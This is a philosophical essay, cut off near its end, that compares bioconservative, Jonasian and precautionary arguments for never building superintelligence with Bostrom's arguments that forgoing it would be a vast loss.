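# Bioconservative and Moral-Humility Arguments Against Building Superintelligence

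## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains. Most people who object to building one think it would be dangerous. A smaller and older body of thought holds that people should accept limits on how far they remake the world and themselves, in some cases even where the remaking would go well. The philosopher Hans Jonas, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the American writers Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, and many religious thinkers have defended such limits. Most of them wrote about cloning, genetic enhancement or technology in general rather than superintelligence, so applying their arguments to it takes some work. The arguments might show that humanity would lose nothing of value by never building superintelligence, or only that it has reason to be careful.

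The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that outdid every mathematician but no diplomat would not qualify.

Forecasters and developers think superintelligence is close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows the work by much. In July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that the AI "singularity" had already arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, according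 to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of forecasts in which Mowshowitz (2026) also noted that there are still many sceptics.

### Delaying, banning until a condition is met, and never building

People who say "stop" may want any of three things. Some want superintelligence to be built later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told an audience at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, according to Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats delay as a trade-off. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the odds of catastrophe, but people also die each year of things that superintelligence might have cured. On that approach, the only reason to wait is to make what comes afterwards better.

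Others want a conditional ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition that stays in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Scientists could in principle settle the first condition, but the public could withhold its support for any reason, including a plain dislike of the idea. Somebody who hopes for superintelligence in thirty years and somebody who hopes never to see it can therefore both sign in good faith.

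The third choice is to forgo superintelligence, which means never building it. A speaker who says "never" does not always mean this. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" if building it meant losing human control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They preferred never building it to building it without control, but not to building it with control. In the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. They proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This is a loose conditional ban, since they left open where the first threshold should lie and who would enforce it.

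The length of a proposed ban also doesn't reliably show whether its supporters want it to be permanent, or how long it will last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, propose a treaty with no end date. Yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. A temporary ban can also become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which later became part of a programme to close every nuclear plant in the country.

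The distinction between delaying and forgoing superintelligence matters because people would lose much more by forgoing it. They would miss everything a good superintelligence would ever have brought, rather than only what they miss while they wait. This is why many philosophers think forgoing it would be a very great loss.

### Bioconservatism and the humility traditions

Bioconservatism is the view that the existing human condition has a value that technology should not override. It took its present shape in arguments over cloning and enhancement between about 1997 and 2007. In 1997, news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, set off a public debate about cloning people, and Kass published an argument against human cloning the same year. Fukuyama's main text on biotechnology followed in 2002. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, published *Beyond Therapy*. Kass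 chaired the Council, and Sandel was a member. *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, a New York Sun review by a former Council staff member, traced Sandel's argument from a 2002 paper for the Council, through a 2004 magazine essay, to his book *The Case against Perfection* (2007).

*Enhancing Conservatism* (Roache and Savulescu, 2016) distinguishes two groups of opponents of bioconservatism. Transhumanists welcome technology that would lift human limits such as our lifespan or ordinary intelligence. Bioliberals need not welcome it, but they think only harm or unfairness could justify a ban. The main dispute is that bioconservatives object to such technology even when it would be neither harmful nor unfair.

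The label "bioconservative" is rough. Bostrom, who defends transhumanism, applied it to Kass, Fukuyama, the law professor George Annas, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and others, and in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) he described them as often seeking broad bans on promising enhancements. Sandel does not fit that description neatly. He opposes cloning to produce a chosen kind of child, but in *The Ethical Implications of Human Cloning* (2005) he defended cloning embryos for stem-cell research as "a noble exercise of our human ingenuity". Jonas, Joy and the religious writers fit still less well, and "humility traditions" is a looser name for the whole group. They all suspect that being able to remake something is a poor reason for doing it.

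Enhancement changes people, whereas a superintelligence would be a new thing alongside them and could leave every human gene as it is. An argument about the worth of human birth or the human body therefore needs an extra step before it applies to a machine, and that step is often the weakest in the argument.

### Four things that "we should not build it" can mean

Suppose a government plans to dam a wild river. The dam would bring power and a steady supply of water to a poor town, but it would flood a valley. Four people oppose it, each for a different reason.

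Anna thinks that the valley with the river running through it is worth at least as much as the valley with the dam, even after she counts the town's electricity. This is a claim about value, meaning which outcomes are better or worse. The same claim about superintelligence is that a world without it would be no worse than a world with it, even counting the cures and wealth. Of the four claims, only this one implies that forgoing superintelligence is no loss. It is also the hardest to defend, because Anna must explain to the town what the river is worth and why the electricity does not outweigh it. Roache and Savulescu read bioconservatives as making this kind of claim about enhancement, namely that it would destroy goods more valuable than the ones it would bring.

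Ben agrees that the dam would make things better on the whole. He still thinks the government may not build it, because it once promised the people downstream that it would leave the river alone. Philosophers call this a constraint, a limit on what one may do even to bring about a better outcome. A common example is that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Someone who reasons like Ben about superintelligence might hold that no company or country may change everyone's life so much without their consent. They can admit that forgoing superintelligence would be a terrible loss and still think we have to bear it.

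Carla objects to the people who want the dam. The minister sees idle horsepower in the river, and she thinks something is wrong with a person who can see nothing else there. Sandel's central objection to enhancement is of this type. His 2004 magazine essay *The Case Against Perfection* argues that the deepest problem with enhancement lies less in the perfection that parents or athletes seek than in "the human disposition it expresses and promotes." If enhancement *expresses* a bad disposition, the fault is already there, whatever happens next. If it *promotes* one, it has a bad effect, and a society with less humility may simply be a worse society. This second objection starts to turn into Anna's claim.

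Unlike Anna's objection, Carla's also depends on motive. Nobody would accuse families of hubris for wanting the same dam because their water is foul. Sandel makes room for this when he says that a hiker who carves his initials in an ancient sequoia fails to respect it, but that respect for the forest allows felling a tree for a weighty purpose that suits the nature of the thing. By the same reasoning, Carla would object to a researcher who wants superintelligence in order to be master of nature, but not to one who wants it in order to cure dementia, even if they built identical machines.

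Dev, an engineer, thinks the dam might burst and worries about a species of fish that lives nowhere else. His stance is precautionary, meaning that he holds back because the harm might be grave or irreversible. Most current opposition to superintelligence is precautionary. Bostrom took the same stance in 2005, during the enhancement debate, when he made one demand of its builders, that they should have to make a strong case that launching it would be safer than the alternative.

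Two changes to the story help tell the four apart. In the first, engineers establish beyond doubt that the dam will hold and the fish will survive. In the second, nobody builds the dam, but a landslide blocks the valley and creates the same lake, with the same benefits to the town.

| Reason for opposing the dam | The dam is certain to hold | A landslide makes the same lake | Is it a loss to leave the river alone? |
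|---|---|---|---|
| Value (Anna) | Still opposed | Regrets it | No |
| Constraint (Ben) | Still opposed | No complaint, may be glad | Yes |
| Character (Carla) | Still opposed | No complaint | Perhaps; her claim leaves it open |
| Precaution (Dev) | Drops the objection | Fears it will give way | Yes, if the dam would have held |

The landslide comparison is useful, even though no landslide will produce a superintelligence, because it separates people who care how the world turns out from people who care what we do to it. The traditions of humility contain both. One writer can also belong in several rows. Roache and Savulescu read bioconservatives as making a claim about value, which is Anna's row, but suggest that we might also see them as adopting virtue ethics, the approach to morality that starts from good character, which is Carla's.

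The reasoning in Dev's row can support never building superintelligence, not just delaying it. In Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only the life expectancy of people now alive, the best policy is usually to wait a few years at most. But if the starting risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, the best policy is never to launch. Someone can therefore believe that a safe superintelligence would be wonderful and still oppose ever building one.

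### The safe case

The safe case is the supposition, made for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be safe and would benefit people. It is used to identify which objections remain when danger is set aside.

Sandel argues in this way about biotechnology. He grants that cloning is unsafe and likely to produce children with serious abnormalities, then asks whether anything would still be wrong with it if clones ran no greater risk than naturally conceived offspring. In the 2005 paper, he answers that cloning would still be objectionable, though "it is not easy to say why". He asks the same question about muscle-building gene therapy, which he imagines to be no riskier than hard weight training. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, he calls the safety argument the "least controversial and least interesting objection" and sets aside other objections too. He imagines steroids that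 are available to every player, a mood-brightening drug that is cheap, and parents who choose the sex of their children without destroying embryos, in a society that does not prefer boys and ends up with a balanced ratio. He thinks something troubling remains in each of these cases.

Applied to superintelligence, the supposition answers Dev's objection, but Anna, Ben and Carla could accept it and still object. It would satisfy the first condition in the Future of Life Institute's statement. It would probably also satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, if Bostrom is right about what they ultimately want.

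How many concerns the supposition of safety removes depends on what "safe" includes. The Future of Life Institute's list runs from extinction through loss of control to economic obsolescence and loss of dignity. The supposition plainly removes extinction. It may not remove obsolescence, since a machine that did exactly as its owners asked could still leave nobody else with work that anyone needed. Loss of control is harder to classify. Altman and Brockman treat it as what safeguards exist to prevent, so for them a safe superintelligence is one that people still control. But if a superintelligence took over the running of the world and governed it kindly and well, without harming anyone, a person who still objected would be making a claim about value, that self-government is worth having for its own sake. In the cleanest version of the safe case, people also keep control, and the question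 is what Anna, Ben and Carla can still argue.

An objection that remains when we suppose a technology is safe may still be a bad one. Sandel's evidence that something is wrong with safe cloning is that it still seems wrong to him and to many others. Roache and Savulescu reply that bioliberals do not share this intuition, and that such intuitions fade with familiarity. They mention Raymond Vande Wiele, who sabotaged a colleague's early attempt at IVF and a decade later became co-director of an IVF clinic. Unease about safe superintelligence may also really be fear of an unsafe one, because it is hard to set aside a well-founded fear by supposing that the danger is gone.

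Roache and Savulescu also go further than Sandel's supposition. They imagine an enhancement that gives people more of what bioconservatives prize, such as wisdom, humility and an appreciation of life as a gift, and ask on what grounds a bioconservative could refuse it. This supposition separates Anna from Ben and Carla, which assuming safety alone cannot do. If a superintelligence would leave people wiser, humbler and more grateful for what they have, without taking away anything else they valued, Anna has no reason left to oppose it. Anyone who still objects is relying on a constraint or on a complaint about the builders, and has conceded that never building it would be a loss.

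## The case that never building superintelligence would be a great loss

People who agree that forgoing superintelligence would be a loss can still disagree about how large it would be. Bostrom has argued for more than twenty years that losses of this kind are enormous. Some of his arguments appeal to the number of people who could one day live, some to kinds of life that human minds can't reach, and some to the life expectancy of people alive today. These arguments rest on different premises, so rejecting one doesn't necessarily answer the others.

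### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) makes the argument from numbers in *Astronomical Waste*. Stars give off energy that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with good lives, so each year before such a civilisation spreads into space, the good lives that energy could have supported are lost.

Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. He assumes that a civilisation could use each star's energy to run about 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If a computer can run a human mind, each star could support 10²⁵ minds at once and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay in using that energy would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second.

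Readers who doubt that a computer could live a human life can use Bostrom's second estimate, which counts only flesh-and-blood people. It assumes ten billion people per star and still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second. That is about a quadrillion times smaller than his first estimate, but he cares only that both are huge.

To turn missing lives into a loss of value, he needs two more premises. One is that the lives would be worth living, which he thinks likely for any civilisation able to settle a supercluster. The other is that value adds up, so a good life counts for as much however many others exist and whenever it is lived. He allows both conditions to be loosened somewhat. A person can accept them without being a utilitarian, since the value might lie in friendship, noble character or beauty rather than pleasure. A bioconservative who cares about human flourishing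 therefore doesn't escape the argument just by rejecting utilitarianism. They would need a stronger claim, such as that one flourishing planet is as good as a billion.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters more than speed, although the argument seems to recommend building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a century's moratorium would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one chance in ten million.

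The astronomical argument therefore strongly favours delaying superintelligence but strongly opposes never building it. If a permanent ban would forfeit the whole future, a temporary ban that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would not be worth a two per cent chance of becoming permanent. Bostrom has since described how a ban could become permanent without anybody choosing it. When the launch date arrives, people may postpone it again and again, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

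### Stagnation as an existential catastrophe

In the 2003 paper, an existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom's 2013 definition keeps both parts, and his list of existential catastrophes includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. If humanity lived peacefully on Earth for another half a billion years and then died out with the planet, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe by this definition.

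It is less clear whether forgoing superintelligence counts as stagnation. A civilisation that never built one would fall short of maturity in at least that respect, but the definition requires a drastic loss, and such a civilisation might still do nearly everything else that is possible. The 2013 wording also refers to the potential for *desirable* development. Anna disagrees about what is desirable, since she thinks the undammed valley is worth at least as much as the dammed one, so she could accept the definition and deny that it applies. Calling stagnation a catastrophe therefore can't settle the dispute with her.

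*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. The distinction matters if people forgo superintelligence by choice. Suppose every generation keeps the knowledge needed to build a superintelligence but freely decides not to. Humanity would keep its potential, but if Bostrom is right about the benefits, it would still lose most of the value.

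### Ways of living that human minds cannot reach

Bostrom's argument about the quality of life comes from the debate over human enhancement. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as someone with at least one of three capacities far beyond what any present human could attain without new technology. The capacities are staying healthy and active, thinking (which includes appreciating music and humour), and feeling. An otherwise ordinary person who stayed vigorous until the age of 300 would qualify. Bostrom sets aside cost, danger and social effects, much as the safe case does, and argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most of us could benefit from becoming posthuman.

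He begins with what people already want. They spend heavily on medicine and education, and those who already have a lot of some ability often want more of it. A gifted musician will usually work harder at music than someone with no ear for it, though Bostrom admits that his evidence for this is anecdotal. If extra ability is worth having all the way up the human range, it would be odd for it to stop being worth having exactly where the range ends. (The reversal test, which he devised with the philosopher Toby Ord, turns a similar thought into a check for bias.)

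He adds that we may be like children, who can't see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love. There may be emotions that our brains can't produce but that we would prize if we could feel them. The range of lives open to posthumans is far larger than the range open to us, and he sees no reason to think that the smaller range contains all the best ones. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and a sea stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land probably contains something of great value.

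This is a good argument that better lives are possible, but it gives us little idea of how much better they would be. The larger range must also contain worse lives, as Bostrom grants, so it benefits only people who can choose well within it. The tribe also already knows what a useful resource looks like. We can say that a child who never grew up would miss something because we have grown up and know what love is, but nobody has experienced posthuman emotions. Bostrom presents his argument as defeasible, not as a proof.

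The 2008 paper is about changing people, and it discusses superintelligence as a way to do so. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology it brings. Human labour and effort are then no longer needed. According to the publisher's summary (Simon & Schuster, *Deep Utopia*), human nature becomes fully malleable, and one of the book's questions is which old values people would have to sacrifice. So even this best case involves losses, and a defender of human limits could accept the whole picture and still dispute whether the gains are worth them.

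### People who are alive now

Bostrom's 2026 timing model counts only people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas many critics have compared it to Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

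(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. It also assumes that people care about the distant future as much as the near future. If they discount future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's formulas put it at about 44%. At that discount rate, if the risk is 50% and safety research is making no progress, the best policy in his tables is never to launch. If life afterwards would be twice as good, he recommends launching at 50% but still never at 80%. He also allows for people who value 1,400 years at less than 35 times the value of 40; few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining years and dying at once.

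In a fuller version, the risk falls as research continues, and the question is when to stop waiting. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. People should wait for as long as another year of research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths cost during that year. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the answer is 9.4 years. At a starting risk of 20% it is eight months, and at 5% they should launch immediately.

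Bostrom then supposes that safety research speeds up once there is a working system to study. In one scenario the technology is five years away, the starting risk is 50%, and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year until the system exists. The best pause at that point is about 1.3 years. He sums up the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't treat it as a policy recommendation, partly because a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes.

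The mathematician Olle Haggstrom counts the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Someone could share this fear and still agree that people would lose a great deal by never having a safe superintelligence.

Another objection, closer to the humility traditions, is that a human life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would justify much longer delays. He replies that people confuse great age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people in poor health want to go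 on living, but weaker evidence about whether anyone would want a fourth century of life. The 97% figure depends on lives that last for centuries.

### How much depends on people who would never exist

Nearly all of the astronomical loss consists of lives that would never begin, so somebody who thinks that we do no harm by failing to create people can set aside almost the whole figure. The remaining loss could still be far greater than that from any war or plague in history. If superintelligence gave each of the roughly eight billion people now alive the full 1,360 extra years, they would gain about 11 trillion years of life, or some 140 billion lifetimes of 80 years. On the more cautious of Bostrom's 2003 estimates, delay loses that many potential lives in less than a fiftieth of a second.

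The two ways of counting also lead to different conclusions about delay. If every possible future person counts, a 150-year delay loses very little of the possible value, while never building superintelligence loses almost all of it. If only people now alive count, a 150-year ban is about as bad as a permanent one, because nearly everyone superintelligence could have helped will have died before the ban ends. Including later generations doesn't change this much. Bostrom points out in the 2003 paper that our choices affect which people will be born, so a ban typically wouldn't make any particular future person worse off.

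Both ways of counting have some intuitive support. A couple who decide against having a child don't seem to have harmed anyone. But if everyone now alive decided against it and humanity ended, most people would think something terrible had happened, even though nobody had died early. Someone moved by the second case needn't accept the figure of 10²⁹ lives per second, since they might want humanity to continue for a long time without caring whether it fills one planet or a trillion.

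### How much narrower AI could provide

People who forgo superintelligence could still use an AI that surpassed every biologist but not experts in other fields. AI systems that fall short of superintelligence already prove new theorems. If narrower AI also learned to slow ageing, the argument from present lives would lose most of its force. In Bostrom's simple model, if narrower AI alone raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, superintelligence would add no years, and no risk would be worth taking for longer life. Even then, if superintelligence made life twice as good, people should accept a risk of up to 50%.

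Bostrom accepts the general point. He says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, with fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would bring today. But he doubts that medicine will improve so quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach billions of people. Those trials might slow a superintelligence's treatments too, but in his simple model, a ten-year delay in the benefits would lower the 97% threshold only to about 96%. He also thinks powerful AI short of superintelligence could raise death rates for a while, for instance by making biological weapons easier to produce.

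Narrower AI might also recover much of the astronomical loss. Bostrom's cautious estimate requires only ordinary people living around other stars, and by his own arithmetic even a long delay in getting there would lose little. If a civilisation without superintelligence took a million years longer to settle the galaxy, the loss would equal that from a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction.

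Surviving into the far future without superintelligence would be difficult. Bostrom expects the dangers from other technologies to grow and thinks a superintelligence could protect us from many of them. If humanity faced a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every year, its chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be less than one in 20,000. Someone who thinks people can bring the yearly risk close to zero by themselves can believe that humanity could still have most of the far future without superintelligence. But they would also have to explain how a ban on superintelligence could hold in settlements light years apart, any of which might decide to build one.

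## Hans Jonas: responsibility for the continued existence of humanity

Like Bostrom, the philosopher Hans Jonas put the survival of humanity first, but he didn't base this on counting future lives. He thought people ought to go on existing even if the world would always contain more unhappiness than happiness.

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German Jew who studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933, fought against Hitler in the British army and later taught in New York. His main work on technology is *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas (1973) had already set out its opening argument in *Technology and Responsibility*. He wrote about damage to nature, drugs that control behaviour, longer lives and genetic engineering, but not about superintelligence.

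### A new kind of action and a new imperative

Jonas begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at people's ability to cross the winter sea, plough the earth and trap wild animals. But nothing people do in the play exhausts the earth or the sea. People could ruin a city, but another would eventually rise. Ethics therefore dealt with people who were alive at the same time and could affect one another, and nobody needed scientific knowledge to behave well.

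Jonas thinks modern technology has ended this arrangement. Its effects reach the whole planet, accumulate and often can't be undone, so each generation acts in circumstances that earlier ones didn't foresee. To act responsibly we would have to know the distant effects of our actions, but our ability to predict them hasn't kept up with our power to act. He concludes that ignorance is itself a reason for restraint. He thinks people, who were once humble because they were weak, should now be humble because their power exceeds their wisdom.

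Superintelligence fits this description well. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess champion would play as well as the champion, and nobody can foresee in detail what a mind far better than ours would do. But we also don't know what will happen if nobody builds one, and Jonas's argument from ignorance doesn't by itself show whether we should fear building it more than not building it.

Jonas next argues that older moral rules can't protect the future. Kant told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, gives the example of economic growth. "There should be growth" looks like a principle everybody could adopt, yet it might ruin the world for later generations. Jonas sees no self-contradiction in one generation enjoying itself and leaving no successors, so Kant's test can't rule it out.

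He therefore proposes a new imperative, to act so that the effects of what you do "are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addresses it mainly to governments, since one person's choices rarely affect whether humanity survives. The word "genuine" means that survival is not enough, and that we would have failed our descendants if they lived on as contented animals who could no longer tell right from wrong.

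### Fear as a way of finding out what matters

A genuine human life is hard to define, so Jonas proposes a "heuristics of fear", in which we consult our fears to learn what we value. People recognise a bad thing sooner than they can describe the good it threatens. Jonas mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which drugs keep everyone content. A reader who recoils from that society learns that she wants something besides contentment, even if she couldn't have named it beforehand.

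The same exercise works for superintelligence. If you are disturbed by the idea of one governing the world kindly and well, you probably value people running their own affairs. But the exercise doesn't show how much you value this or whether you should. Someone else may be more disturbed by a future in which children still die of leukaemia because nobody built a superintelligence.

Jonas also uses fear to choose between predictions. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are this high, he wants people to give the bad forecast priority over the good one. We fear our own violent death without being taught to, but we have to train ourselves to fear for people who don't exist yet.

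Jonas admitted that giving priority to the bad forecast was one-sided. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains that he defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault you are more prone to. According to *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), he also wrote that hope and daring should lead in some ages, though not in his own. So this priority corrects for an age that trusts technology too much. That makes it a better argument for waiting than for never building superintelligence, because a wiser age might not need the correction.

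Henriques applies the rule to AI to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. He argues that the mere possibility of extinction is reason enough to stop, because continuing would kill everyone if AI's critics are right, while a pause would only slow technology and economic competition if the enthusiasts are right.

This makes the pause look much less harmful than it might be. Henriques quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. At the present rate, nearly 1.9 billion people will die in the next thirty years, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. Extinction would still be worse. But once both pausing and building could do great harm, it matters how likely each harm is, and Henriques wanted an argument that worked without probabilities. He also wants only a conditional ban, lasting until there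 is enough evidence to rule out the worst forecasts.

Fear can also mislead. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue that films such as *Terminator* have made superintelligence a glamorous danger. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, and suspect that worry about superintelligence is displacing worry that climate change deserves. They judge a change in worry by whether it comes from new evidence or from something else, such as a film.

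They don't estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves, so they show how we might be fearing it too much without showing that we are. AI has also become far more capable since they wrote, and by their own test that is a proper reason to worry more. Still, their point exposes a gap in Jonas's method, which ranks bad forecasts above good ones but gives no way to rank two bad forecasts against each other.

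### The wager rule

Jonas then argues that no one may make "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" a stake in a gamble. He can't forbid every risk to other people's interests, because nearly everything we do carries some. But in his view humanity has no right to commit suicide, so even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not justify gambling with its existence or essence.

Jonas does allow a leader to risk a nation's whole future to save it from something terrible, but never to make a tolerable life better. He thinks we can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Most large technological gambles aim at improvement, so the exception doesn't cover them.

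In Bostrom's simple model, the prospect of much longer lives can justify a risk of extinction of up to 97%. For Jonas, the size of the benefit is irrelevant, and even a cure for every disease would not justify a 1% risk.

The rule is hard to apply when every option risks extinction. Suppose that building superintelligence carries a 5% chance of extinction and not building it carries a 2% chance, perhaps because of engineered plagues that a superintelligence would have prevented. If the rule forbids every course that puts humanity's existence at stake, it forbids both, but we have to do one or the other.

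The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that regulators should act against serious dangers before the science is certain. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that strong versions of the principle are paralysing, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks. He thinks people don't notice this because they look at only some of the risks.

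Jonas is more exposed to this objection than most defenders of precaution. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that the legal precautionary principle calls for provisional measures, which regulators adjust as they learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away and that a merely possible catastrophe was enough to justify restraint, but almost any policy could end in catastrophe.

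There are two natural ways to rescue the rule. We could apply it only to what people do, so that a risk we merely fail to prevent is not a wager, or we could choose whichever course is less likely to end humanity. Both give the same answer in the original example, but not if we swap the numbers.

| How to read the wager rule | Building 5%, not building 2% | Building 2%, not building 5% |
|---|---|---|
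| No course may risk extinction | Forbids both | Forbids both |
| No act may risk extinction | Don't build | Don't build |
| Choose the smaller risk of extinction | Don't build | Build |

Jonas forbids staking humanity in "the hazards of action", which suggests that his rule prohibits acts that put humanity's existence at risk. But his reasons for the rule support reading it as a requirement to choose the smallest risk of extinction. He thinks we have a duty to make sure that there are people in the future, and somebody who accepts a 5% chance of extinction when 2% was available fulfils that duty poorly. On this reading, Jonas has no objection to superintelligence as such. If building it were the safest course, he would have to favour it, though the benefits that impress Bostrom would count for nothing, whereas expected-value reasoning would weigh them too.

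He could also reply that the choice leaves out other options. If engineered plagues are the danger, governments could reduce the 2% risk without a superintelligence by controlling the laboratories that might make them. That is the right first response, and it may be enough. But if some risk remains with or without a superintelligence, people still have to compare the two risks.

### Why there should be people at all

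Jonas still has to explain why humanity ought to continue. In the 1973 paper he admits he is stuck, because science has taught people to see nature as containing no values. His later answer starts with living things.

Unlike a stone, a mouse must keep taking in food and air and replacing the matter it is made of to survive. Jonas concludes that the mouse has a stake in its own survival, and so nature contained purposes long before it contained human minds. He then claims that being able to have purposes is good in itself, and that we know this by intuition. Since human beings are also the only living things that can take responsibility for others, he concludes that our first duty is to make sure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist.

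Jonas's model of responsibility is the newborn child. An adult who finds a baby alone doesn't need a theory to know that somebody must look after it. The baby has promised nothing and can give nothing in return, but it needs help and the adult has the power to help. He thinks we are in a similar position towards humanity's future, because we now have the power to decide whether humanity will continue to exist.

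The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the baby exists and will suffer if we leave it, whereas people who are never born can't suffer from not being born. Jonas saw this problem and said the duty is owed to "the idea of Man" rather than to particular future people. But it is much harder to see why an idea should need anything than to see what a crying baby needs.

The most common objection to Jonas is that he derives an "ought" from an "is". Mice try to stay alive, but it doesn't follow that it is good for them to succeed, just as it doesn't follow that we should help a virus because it spreads. Jonas calls the ban on such inferences a dogma. He thinks it assumes the scientific picture of a world without values, which is what is in dispute.

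Guillaume offers a better diagnosis. He thinks Jonas's argument contains values from the start, so Jonas doesn't slip from facts to values by accident, but the argument risks being circular. Jonas half admits this in an endnote that Dinneen found, where he says his axiom about purposes exploits our spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views. So the argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already think a living world is better than a dead one. Most people do think so, and they can accept the imperative without his biology. His biology matters more for what he says about machines.

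### Machines without needs

If what matters is that the world contains beings who can have purposes and take responsibility, a superintelligence might be able to take our place. Jonas argued against this possibility in "Cybernetics and Purpose", a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Norbert Wiener and his colleagues had proposed that a machine acts with purpose if it corrects its own course towards a target, as a homing torpedo does. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it and has none of its own. A machine still exists after being switched off for a week, but an organism has to keep going to exist, which is why it has needs. As Di Paolo puts it, metabolism already gives an organism an interest in how its interactions with its surroundings turn out.

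If Jonas's argument applies to a torpedo, it also applies to a superintelligence, because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. A superintelligence could outthink everyone and still have nothing at stake. For Jonas, nothing would matter to anyone in a world of such machines without people.

Simulated people don't metabolise, so Jonas would presumably say that nobody is there to benefit. That would also undercut the larger of Bostrom's two estimates of astronomical waste, which counts simulated people. The cautious estimate would be unaffected because it counts only biological people.

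The argument has two problems. The first is that needing to eat may be only one way to acquire interests. Jonas wrote that "life can be known only by life", meaning that we recognise inner life in animals because we have bodies ourselves. If that is how we know about minds, we may be unable to tell whether a machine has a mind, which is different from knowing that it doesn't.

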